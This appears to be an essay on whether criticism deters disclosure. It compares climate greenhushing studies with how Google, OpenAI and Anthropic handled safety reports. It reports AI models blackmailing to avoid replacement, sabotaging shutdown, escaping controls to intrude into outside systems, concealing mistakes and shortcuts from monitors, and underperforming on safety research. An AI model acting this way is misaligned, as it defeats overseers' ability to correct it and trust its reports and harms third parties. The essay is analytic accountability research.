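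Hulbert (2026), in *Sounds of silence*, reports a newer estimate from "Value of Silence" by Singh and colleagues that up to a quarter of companies greenhush. Singh and colleagues define greenhushing more strictly than South Pole does, as making substantive environmental improvements and choosing not to communicate them. The estimate is an upper limit, and the share of companies that are quiet does not alone show why they are quiet.

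Any such estimate depends on how researchers measure performance and disclosure. They usually score companies on both and look for those that are high on performance and low on disclosure. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) calls these companies "silent green." But raters often disagree about environmental and social performance. The correlation between different agencies' ratings is often below 0.60, compared with nearly 0.99 for credit ratings.

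Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki measured the gap between talk and action at 200 large European companies. They scored disclosure by a climate rating from CDP, a nonprofit that collects companies' environmental data, and scored action by emissions intensity. Companies in a leading stock index had a gap 0.78 higher than the rest, meaning they talked more relative to what they did. This difference disappeared when the researchers replaced the CDP rating with an environmental score from the data company LSEG for the same companies. Companies using more renewable energy had smaller gaps under both measures.

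They studied exaggeration, but measures of silence have the same problem. A manufacturer could count as silent green on one rating and ordinary on another, even though its disclosures hadn't changed. The scores are also relative, so if every company disclosed twice as much, some would still be rated quieter than their performance deserved. Both scores for the panel of 1,512 companies came from an LSEG database, so it is unclear whether the inverted U would hold with another provider's data.

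Together, the surveys and corporate studies make it likely that some companies with real achievements say little about them, but they do not establish that a quarter of companies do this or that the practice has grown.

### Whether scrutiny falls on companies that speak up

The deterrence claim also depends on disclosers attracting more trouble than silent companies. Luo, Meier and Oberholzer-Gee (2012) studied something close to this and found that newspapers were more likely to report an oil spill when the company responsible had a good record on social responsibility. Spills are a fairer test than complaints about published targets because silent companies have spills too. But a company can have a good record without publishing a pledge, and the newspapers were reporting on spills rather than on anything the companies had published.

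Moist (2026) describes a study, co-authored by Gautam Pant at the University of Illinois, which found that more media attention to companies' climate actions could reduce financial performance for companies that already polluted little, even when the coverage was positive. If that is right, companies can lose financially from the publicity that disclosure brings even without hostile critics, and gentler criticism would not prevent that loss.

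Evidence from Britain suggests that staying silent about climate risks can hurt a company's share price. Researchers at Henley Business School examined the financial reports of listed companies from 1996 to 2018 and tracked their share prices after natural disasters hit places where they operated. The school's *Greenhushing* reports that companies that had disclosed their exposure to climate risks lost less value than companies that had disclosed nothing, but those that had also described their plans for adapting lost as much as the silent ones.

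Investors may have found the plans too vague to be credible, or they may have taken them as a sign of weakness. They rewarded risk disclosures but not adaptation plans, so the effect of publishing depended on what a company published. A company that noticed this might drop the adaptation plans and keep the risk disclosures.

### How companies respond to scrutiny

The clearest evidence that scrutiny reduces disclosure concerns scrutiny by a government regulator. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2025) reports a study by Mark Zakota, an accounting researcher there, of more than 60,000 earnings calls by 2,811 American companies between 2002 and 2019. On these calls, executives discuss results with investors and can mostly choose whether to talk about the environment. When companies faced inspections or enforcement by the Environmental Protection Agency, their voluntary environmental disclosure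 fell by an average of 18 percent in quantity and quality.

The study has a large sample and finds a sizeable effect, and it shows that companies can respond to scrutiny by saying less. But the agency can impose penalties, so a company under investigation has a good legal reason to keep executives from discussing the subject. A scathing report from a campaign group creates a different kind of risk. The agency was also examining what companies did to the environment, so the study does not show what happens when someone attacks a disclosure.

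Companies may go quiet before anyone criticizes them. *Environmental Penalties and Green Talk evidence from conference calls* (De Amicis and Falconieri, 2025) studied American companies from 2012 to 2022 and found that chief executives talked less about the environment in conference calls just before an environmental penalty was announced. Public criticism of the penalty could not have caused this drop, because the public had not yet heard about it. The drop is also not greenhushing, since the companies had bad news to avoid. A researcher who compared only the years before and after the bad publicity could easily mistake it for deterrence by critics.

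Other kinds of pressure have been associated with more disclosure. Reid and Toffel (2009) found that American companies were more likely to disclose their climate strategies publicly if shareholders had filed environmental resolutions against them or others in their industry. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) compared companies across many countries and found that heavily polluting companies were less likely to publish only flattering information, especially in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny.

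These findings are easier to reconcile with Zakota's if we consider what each kind of pressure required of the company. A shareholder who asks for a climate report is criticizing the company for not disclosing, and the company can satisfy the shareholder by publishing one. Exposure to scrutiny makes a selective report riskier, because someone may notice what is missing. Both pressures make silence or vagueness worse for the company, whereas an investigation into pollution gives it no similar reason to disclose. This explanation fits the studies, but none of them tests it by comparing the kinds of pressure directly, and shareholders may have targeted companies that were already close to disclosing.

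There may also be less criticism than companies fear. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Nature Climate Change*, followed companies whose emissions targets expired in 2020 and found that missed targets attracted little attention. Many companies stopped reporting on their targets before the deadline. If hardly anyone notices a missed target, criticism of broken climate pledges cannot have hurt companies much. It might still deter a company whose executives remember one famous scandal and overestimate their chance of causing another, but the remedy would be to show them how rarely that happens rather than to soften the criticism.

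### Law, politics and missing data

South Pole's later survey asked companies that were cutting back why they were doing so, and companies could give several reasons:

| Reason for reducing climate communications | Share of companies cutting back |
|---|---|
| Changing regulation or stricter industry requirements | 57% |
| More scrutiny from customers | 45% |
| Not enough data to support claims | 43% |
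| More scrutiny from the media | 41% |
| Lack of clear guidance on climate claims | 41% |
| Pressure and scrutiny from investors | 38% |

*Net Zero and Beyond*, the report on the earlier survey, concluded that the exact reasons companies kept quiet about their targets were unclear. It suggested that they might fear critics, doubt they could meet the targets or lack expertise, or that such targets had become too ordinary to announce. Yet the press release said the report "found" that media scrutiny, campaigners and lawsuits might be deterring companies. Journalists who relied on the release would have thought the deterrence claim had more evidence than it did.

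In the later survey, companies that were cutting back often gave media scrutiny as a reason, but they were only part of the sample. If they made up 26 percent of it, about one in ten of all the companies surveyed was cutting back and blamed the media at least in part, and if they made up 58 percent, the share was closer to one in four. Scrutiny from investors is harder to interpret because an investor might be complaining that a target is weak or that the company has a target at all.

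Regulation was the top reason overall, and the national figures partly support its importance. France has laws that restrict greenwashing, and 82 percent of French companies said they were reducing their communications, more than in any other country. This too is probably a share of those that found communication harder. American companies faced fewer rules about environmental claims, and 60 percent of them were communicating more. But 79 percent of Swedish companies were also communicating less, and their main reasons were poor data, investors and the media.

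Greenwashing law is working when a company drops a claim because it is false, but the public loses accurate information when a company drops a true claim because its lawyers are unsure what evidence a court would accept. South Pole thought that many companies were treating new rules as, in effect, a ban on climate claims. NewClimate Institute thought that tighter rules, including the European Union directives then in preparation, were pushing companies towards accurate claims. Finding out which happened more often would require checking the withdrawn claims one by one. NewClimate Institute did this for some very large companies, and the claims it names were poor ones.

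The effect may also differ by audience. Kondratjeva and Vitins (2024) studied the EU's proposed Green Claims Directive. They measured companies' communication with investors and consumers separately and found that greenhushing differed between the two. A company might take the word "sustainable" off its packaging and leave its annual report unchanged. A survey covering only "external communications" would not distinguish this company from one that stopped publishing its emissions.

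The effects of law and criticism are also hard to separate. Nike and Delta Air Lines both faced lawsuits over their environmental claims in 2023. An article that accuses a company of greenwashing may embarrass the company for a week, but could cost it millions if the article prompts a lawsuit. Stricter laws can therefore make companies more afraid of critics even if the criticism gets no harsher.

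In the United States, political hostility to environmental investing gives companies another reason to keep quiet. In Wharton Magazine's *Why Some Firms Keep Quiet About ESG*, Mirko Heinle of Wharton describes companies as trapped between looking "not green enough or too green". Even before the current dispute, Kim and Lyon (2015) found that American companies understated their environmental performance to avoid political exposure when their investors favoured deregulation, according to Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki's summary of their work.

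But politics cannot explain why Europeans were the quietest in 2023. Grist thought the American backlash hurt investment firms more than other companies, which may be why most of the Americans in South Pole's survey were still talking. Politics probably matters more now. Earth Hero's *Greenhushing is the New Greenwashing* cites a *Financial Times* report on the 50 largest American companies from June 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. Nearly three-quarters had not retreated from their climate commitments, but a significant number did not intend to discuss them openly. The threat to these companies comes from opponents of climate action, so campaigners could not remove it by praising the companies' targets.

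Some companies may go quiet simply because they lack data. A company that does not know its suppliers' emissions cannot safely advertise a target that covers them. Planet Tracker thinks waiting for outside verification or several years of figures can be sensible. Critics contribute to this silence by asking for evidence, but a company that waits until it has evidence is doing what they wanted.

The climate record therefore supports a limited version of the deterrence claim. Companies sometimes disclose less under scrutiny, and some blame the media when they cut back. But the strongest measured drop in disclosure followed action by a regulator, and companies cited regulation as a reason more often than any critic. None of these studies isolates the effect of outsiders criticizing a voluntary disclosure.

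### What carries over to AI developers

For AI, the most useful climate evidence is the contrast between kinds of pressure. Shareholders who asked for missing climate information tended to get more of it, and an AI developer criticized for publishing no system card can likewise respond by publishing one. There is no comparable reason to expect attacks on a candid passage in a system card to increase disclosure. The company could respond by improving its tests, but it could also leave such passages out of its next card.

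The very large companies in NewClimate Institute's reviews are also a better comparison for AI developers than South Pole's 1,400 respondents. A mid-sized packaging firm can stop talking about its climate target without attracting notice, but leading AI developers are too well known to go quiet unnoticed. They are more likely to keep publishing and change what their documents contain, as Danone did when it dropped one claim and added another.

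*Destination Zero* reports that companies in environmental services, such as recycling and renewable energy, were cutting communications more often than oil companies (88 percent versus 72 percent). South Pole guessed that a business built on being green has more to lose from an accusation of greenwashing. A developer that attracts staff and customers through its reputation for safety could be similarly exposed. But the survey divided 1,400 companies among 14 sectors, and the percentages probably cover only those in each sector that found communication harder, so the difference may be based on a few dozen answers.

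Other parts of the evidence apply less well to AI developers. The 18 percent fall in Zakota's study concerned what companies told investors on earnings calls when a regulator was inspecting them or taking action against them. A system card is a separate document that many readers expect with each new model, so dropping it would be a more visible decision than saying less on a call. The finding that missed climate targets attract little attention may not apply either. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, critics accused it of breaking its word. AI developers have more reason than most manufacturers to expect that someone will compare a revised promise with the original.

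The evidence about AI has no close equivalent to greenwashing law, because that law covers environmental claims and AI developers face different disclosure rules. The backlash against environmental investing also has its own politics. If an AI developer says less, a researcher therefore cannot assume that the causes have the same relative importance as in South Pole's list, where regulation ranked first.

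Silence is also harder to measure in AI safety than in climate. Climate researchers can compare a company's statements with its emissions, even if they disagree about which rating to use. No similar measure exists for how well an AI developer manages severe risks, and much of what outsiders know about its safety work comes from its own documents. A developer that did excellent work and hid it would look the same as one that did very little, so nobody can count silent safe developers the way researchers try to count silent green companies. Outsiders can still compare a developer's documents before and after a particular criticism to see which information disappeared.

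## How to check what AI developers published after being criticized

A reader can check how a developer responded to criticism by recording, with dates, what the company published before the criticism, what the critics objected to, what the company published afterward, and what its rivals did in the same period. People usually quote only what the company published afterward, which means little by itself.

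Suppose a developer reports in its March system card that a model lied to testers in 12 of 100 trials, and newspapers put the figure in their headlines. The developer's June card has no lying test. The headlines may have deterred the developer, but it may also have decided to drop the test in February, before anyone complained, or replaced it because newer models could tell it was a test. If rivals that nobody had criticized dropped similar tests the same spring, the test had probably gone out of date. Deterrence becomes more likely if those rivals all kept theirs.

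If critics complained that a document was missing, a researcher can check whether the company published it and how soon. If they criticized a passage or test in a document, the researcher can check whether the next one still includes it. Page counts and the number of policy versions are equally poor guides to what changed.

This method has a serious weakness because it can't detect documents that were never written. A rival of the criticized company might see the headlines and decide never to test its own models for lying. It would then have no result to hide, and its system card would look the same as if it had never thought of the test. Comparing what developers published before and after the criticism can therefore reveal deterrence when something disappears, but it can never rule deterrence out. Outsiders sometimes discover what a company withheld, as they did with OpenAI in September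 2026, but researchers can't rely on this happening.

The four cases below involve Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Journalists and researchers watch all three closely, so the cases are a poor guide to how a smaller developer would behave.

### Missing system cards in spring 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 but published the safety results weeks later, although it had told the Biden White House that it would publish a report for every significant new model. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model didn't need one because it was not a "frontier" model. OpenAI thereby implied that its frontier models would get cards.

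The critics mostly complained that information was missing. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* objected that for weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model or whether the model had dangerous capabilities. The article also considered whether Google had broken its commitment, but conceded that the White House text might not require a report on the day of release.

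When Google did publish its card, an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to the Fortune article *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025). The expert objected that the card contained too little, so publishing less would not have addressed the criticism. An executive at Google could still have concluded that publishing had only brought a second round of complaints.

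In May, OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub, a website that describes how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and other problems, and how it changes those methods as older tests stop distinguishing meaningfully between models. Goldman saw it as an attempt to show more transparency. The timing fits a response to the criticism over GPT-4.1, though OpenAI may already have been planning the site. The hub also doesn't replace a system card for a particular model.

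OpenAI still received bad publicity after launching the hub. Within days, Palisade Research, a firm that studies dangerous AI capabilities, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. This was not a penalty for disclosure, because Palisade had run its own tests on a model that was already public. OpenAI would have faced the same announcement without the hub.

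OpenAI published a system card with its next flagship model, GPT-5, in August 2025. This is weak evidence that its practice had changed, because its stated rule already called for system cards for frontier models. A better test would be whether it published one for the next model it did not consider a frontier model.

Google's response is less clear. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index credited four companies, including OpenAI but not Google, with reporting risk results on release. That may partly reflect the late Gemini card itself, so the index cannot establish that Google ignored its critics. In early 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta took part in a pilot assessment by METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents that the companies were using internally, which outsiders would otherwise have had little chance to study. METR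 reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

OpenAI published more information soon after critics complained that it had published too little, which suggests that the criticism may have encouraged disclosure rather than deterred it. Google did not become more secretive after being criticized, but it is unclear whether the criticism led it to publish its next results sooner.

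### The headlines about Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages, almost entirely about safety testing. Anthropic was criticized for what the card disclosed, and two findings attracted most of the attention.

In one test, Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that a newer AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation. They designed the scenario so that the model could either accept being shut down or resort to manipulation, and it frequently threatened to expose the affair.

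The other finding was that the model sometimes acted as a whistleblower. If a user gave it tools, told it to "take initiative" and then appeared to be doing something like faking data for a drug study, it might alert the authorities or try to lock the user out.

News outlets reported in headlines that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". People on social media attacked Anthropic over what they called the model's "ratting behavior", and some argued that the results would make users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman praised Anthropic for being open but thought other companies would probably become less open to avoid a similar backlash.

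This is one of the clearest statements of the deterrence claim in AI, and it is specific enough to check. Goldman supported it by pointing out that Google and OpenAI had already delayed system cards. But Google's delay and OpenAI's failure to publish a card both happened before the Opus 4 card came out, so the backlash against Anthropic could not have caused either. At most, they suggest that the two companies were already reluctant to publish.

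In the blog post *Claude 4 You* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Anthropic's critics that its rivals had the same problem. Other users quickly got OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok-3-mini to report wrongdoing, and the journalist Kelsey Piper found that OpenAI's o3 did so at exactly the same point as Opus 4. Mowshowitz quoted David Manheim's comparison: if only one car company publicly tracked how many people its cars killed or injured, its cars would look extremely unsafe, but the company would also have the clearest incentive to reduce the number.

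Mowshowitz also argued that many people were angry because they had heard about the tests out of context and believed that Anthropic was deliberately building or endorsing this behavior. They objected to the model rather than to Anthropic's decision to publish. Anthropic could change the model's behavior to satisfy someone who feared that Claude would call the police, but it would have to keep frightening test results private to satisfy someone who objected to their publication.

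Yet even criticism of the model's behavior partly penalized Anthropic for disclosing it, since most of the critics knew about the behavior only because Anthropic had reported it. If Anthropic had said nothing, the complaints would have come later, though perhaps not much later, since outsiders needed only days to get similar behavior from models whose makers had not warned anyone about it.

A company deterred by this episode would have toned down its later reports. Anthropic published several further findings that critics could use against it:

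- Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, had followed the blackmail result with tests on models from across the industry, including Claude. A year later they published four more case studies from simulations. The AI agents in them covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next and coached whistleblowers.
- In August 2026, Anthropic discussed intrusions by its models into outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and noted that earlier system cards had described both faults.
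- The company's risk report that month revealed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests and answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post written for security specialists, explains that Anthropic had overlooked the gap and, after finding it, retroactively worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk.

The system cards can be compared most directly with the document that drew the criticism. If earlier cards did describe both faults, Anthropic was still reporting unflattering behavior before it had an incident to explain. The company had an interest in saying that they did, because it made the intrusions look less surprising, but anyone can check the cards.

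Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) supports the view that Anthropic had not become less candid. Mowshowitz was initially skeptical of risk reports and rejected several of the main arguments in Anthropic's. But Anthropic's report disclosed alarming facts that the company "did not have to disclose", including that it had trained directly on misaligned behavior during a production run and had left agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored. Mowshowitz's favourable view assumed that Anthropic had not left out the worst without saying so.

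Some of the later disclosures were less voluntary than they look. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions affecting real people during the institute's tests. Anthropic could hardly have kept quiet after that. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that the model had taken such actions in nine of 43 runs.

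Anthropic made another disclosure because it was preparing for outside scrutiny. In July 2026, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and reported three intrusions. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found some that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Without METR's review, the fourth intrusion might have stayed undiscovered, and the public record would have been less accurate and more flattering to Anthropic.

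Goldman's prediction was about other companies, so the way to test it is to look at their behavior. OpenAI and Google both took part in METR's pilot nine months after the Opus 4 headlines, and both published damaging findings about their own models in autumn 2026. These actions do not fit a general retreat from openness. But the headlines may have persuaded someone at a rival company not to run a blackmail test, and comparing published documents could not reveal that.

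Anthropic regularly published unflattering results before the backlash over Opus 4 and kept doing so afterward. The case therefore doesn't fit the claim that criticism deters disclosure, and there is little reason to think the hostile headlines encouraged it either.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's criticism of Anthropic was more expert than the headlines, and METR made it more than once. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of Anthropic's models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The report was written as practice for requirements that the company might adopt later. Anthropic released it with an internal review and a review by METR.

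METR has published four more reviews since then. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report about Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's first full risk report that covers the danger of AI systems automating research and development. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered part of the August report in October, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered another part in November.

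| Date of review | Anthropic's rating of the risk | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed that it was low, but thought some conclusions might be overconfident |
| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Very low | Agreed, but found the evidence in the report inadequate |
| October 2026 | Low | Agreed as a best guess, but found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
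| November 2026 | Low | Agreed, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic each time but rejected much of its reasoning, which readers would miss if they checked only the verdict. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's rating based on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field, suggested that the model was not capable enough. By October, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the low rating mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

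The May review also identified an embarrassing mistake by Anthropic, which had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarizing a survey of how its employees used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence anyway, because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse.

Anthropic responded to several of these objections. Before the October 2025 report came out, METR followed up on arguments in the drafts and obtained more unpublished evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. For the March review, Anthropic showed METR five passages that the public could not read and, according to METR (2026), answered more than two dozen of its questions. Anthropic then sent METR a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed both versions and recommended reading its review of the original, so that people could still see its first objections.

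Revising a report after criticism does not always fix it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the February risk report as well, but METR still concluded in its updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

In a 186-page report in August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the recent security incidents involving its models, so the change is not clear evidence that Anthropic was responding to METR, which had spent months pointing out weak arguments. Anthropic also disclosed in the report that it had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5 and was using it heavily inside the company.

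Anthropic kept publishing as METR's objections became more serious. Its own policy required it to from February 2026, so the reports that followed are weak evidence that it was willing to publish. Its decision to create the requirement is more informative, because it committed to regular reports after completing one pilot and receiving a review that described some of its conclusions as possibly overconfident.

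Anthropic also gave METR more access. On 15 October 2026, it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026). Anthropic would no longer be able to veto METR's publication of its risk analysis. The October review was written under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, but Anthropic made no redactions. The review was critical, so the veto evidently did not stop METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions.

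METR learned more than the public did. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples, withheld from the public version of the August report, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

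By comparison, METR had judged the redactions in the October 2025 report to be justified on balance. METR was seeing much more confidential material by November, so there was more to redact. The higher number of redactions therefore doesn't by itself show that Anthropic became more secretive as METR became more critical.

Anthropic's rivals Google, Meta and OpenAI joined METR's pilot assessment in February 2026, four months after METR criticized Anthropic in its first review. That review was fairly mild, and METR published its harsher ones after the rivals had agreed to take part. Their participation is therefore evidence that moderate expert criticism did not deter them, but it does not show how they would respond to severe criticism.

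METR's case weakly suggests that criticism encourages disclosure rather than deterring it. Anthropic kept publishing, revised reports in response to objections and gave METR better access. But METR is an unusual critic, because Anthropic invited its review, answered its questions and commented on its drafts, and METR accepted the company's overall rating every time. A campaign group that published an attack without warning might get a different response.

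### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

OpenAI had less control over the criticism it faced in 2026. In July, models it was testing escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in and acknowledged that the models had exploited security vulnerabilities and accessed some private data. It called the incident the most severe of its kind so far. Most of the criticism that followed was about what the models had done and how OpenAI had let it happen.

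OpenAI did not disclose a related episode in which its agents took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, and left roughly 17,000 posts there. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not told the public.

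The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. If the report is right, this is the best candidate for deterrence among the four cases, because OpenAI had suffered for one disclosure and its leaders then withheld information that would have made matters worse.

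OpenAI instead said that it followed its usual procedure for security incidents after the Hugging Face break-in because the break-in had harmed a third party's security. It saw the wiki as more like a research finding, for which it had no clear reporting standard. Both explanations could be true, because a company with no rule for disclosing something can more easily postpone disclosure when the timing is bad. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines for serious incidents, which weakens its claim that it had no clear standard.

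On 16 September, less than two weeks after the researchers published their findings, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and reports on six cases. The company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI had committed to publishing the framework in response to the wiki incident. That makes the connection between criticism and disclosure clearer than in the other cases, where it has to be guessed from the timing.

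The six reports described behavior that critics could easily quote. OpenAI found 27 notes in which an unreleased model told itself to ignore its normal constraints, including one telling it to "feel no obligation to be subservient". Another model left itself instructions to conceal mistakes. A third searched public code for exposed access keys and made up earnings figures that it needed but could not get. In two other cases, agents used an internal software store as a message board and uploaded files to public websites although their instructions limited them to local files. In the remaining case, models uploaded data to public sites so that they could cite a web page for an answer they had worked out themselves.

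Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, set out the targets:

| Type of case | Target for a public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation, usually a complex case involving third parties | Longer, possibly with an early notice |

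An employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, but the framework is voluntary and OpenAI can still keep the case private. The targets also don't apply to a case until someone flags it, so a company can meet them and still publish an incident many months after it happened. The earliest incident in the first six reports dated from October 2025, eleven months before publication. OpenAI said it had observed the behavior in all six reports within the previous six months, so it may have noticed that incident long after it took place.

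By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Thirteen new reports in a month is a large increase for a company that had disclosed such behavior irregularly. But a typical case was about three to five months old when the public learned of it.

Some serious incidents took just as long. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, and that the Australian government did not find out until September. The framework gives complex cases involving third parties the most time, so the incidents that outsiders most need to know about may be among the slowest to appear. Developers can have good reasons to delay publication,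 such as fixing a vulnerability before describing it, but these are much weaker reasons to delay telling the organization whose system the agent entered.

Counting published cases overstates how quickly OpenAI became more open. None of the first six seemed to Forlini as serious as the Hugging Face break-in, and a company could keep publishing minor cases while withholding a major one. A better measure would be how long a company takes to tell the people affected after it learns of an incident, calculated separately for serious cases.

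OpenAI's record is consistent with criticism deterring disclosure in August and prompting it from September. Its leaders may have kept the wiki episode quiet because they were already being criticized, but after researchers exposed it, criticism of that silence led to a disclosure system within days. The response would probably have been slower if nobody had found the posts.

Google and OpenAI each published another damaging finding that autumn. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google disclosed that it had accidentally penalized a model for shortcuts it mentioned in its written reasoning. Afterward, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had quietly done worse work on some safety research. The model completed about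 10 percent of graded items when OpenAI presented a task as safety research and about 16 percent when it presented a matching task as capabilities work.

Outsiders would have struggled to discover Google's training accident, so fear of exposure does not explain that report well. OpenAI published its finding on 4 November, when another admission about misbehaving models was sure to attract attention. Both reports are evidence against the idea that a hostile climate stops large developers from volunteering bad news, but they do not show what else the two companies found and decided not to publish.

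## How to judge criticism of a safety policy that has been weakened

Most of the documents in those cases were reports of what a company had already done or found. Nothing a company does later can make an accurate report false, but a company can break a commitment years after making it. Suppose two developers release similar models without testing them for biological risks. One had promised to run the tests and the other had never mentioned them. The danger to the public is the same, but only the first developer has broken its word.

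A company that publishes a commitment gives critics a standard to hold it to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most useful example because the company lists the policy's past versions online, and critics accused Anthropic of abandoning promises in May 2025 and again in February 2026.

### What readers took the 2023 policy to promise

The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 applied to the models of the day and ASL-3 to models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic planned to define most of the details of the higher levels later. It committed to pause training or delay release if its models advanced faster than it could build the safeguards.

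The policy had exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could also amend the policy, as it has pointed out ever since.

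In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls developing the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, before joining Anthropic. The aims were to make companies build safeguards faster, to try out practices regulators might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. Getting one company to pause on its own was never a major part of the plan.

Anthropic's employees often described a firmer commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, meaning that it could not change course when tempted. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes an older exchange in which a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, pointed to the pause clause and called such complaints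 "exceedingly lazy takes".

Hubinger later explained that the comment was about what the policy's text required, not whether Anthropic might change it. Habryka and Mowshowitz were unconvinced because the critic had asked what Anthropic would actually do. The policy's wording supports Hubinger's narrow point, but readers who expected Anthropic to pause after reading that exchange had not misread it.

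A commitment also gives a company something to measure itself against. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several ways it had fallen short of its first policy (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. That may well be true, but outsiders could reasonably have worried about a company that relaxed a deadline just after missing it.

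### The missing definition of ASL-4

In 2023, Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the then-current policy did not define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 version was outdated, that Anthropic had changed how the levels worked in October 2024, and that changes went through a defined process that included board approval.

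After publication, Anthropic added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise was more specific. The promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is approaching the next level, and Anthropic had not published those.

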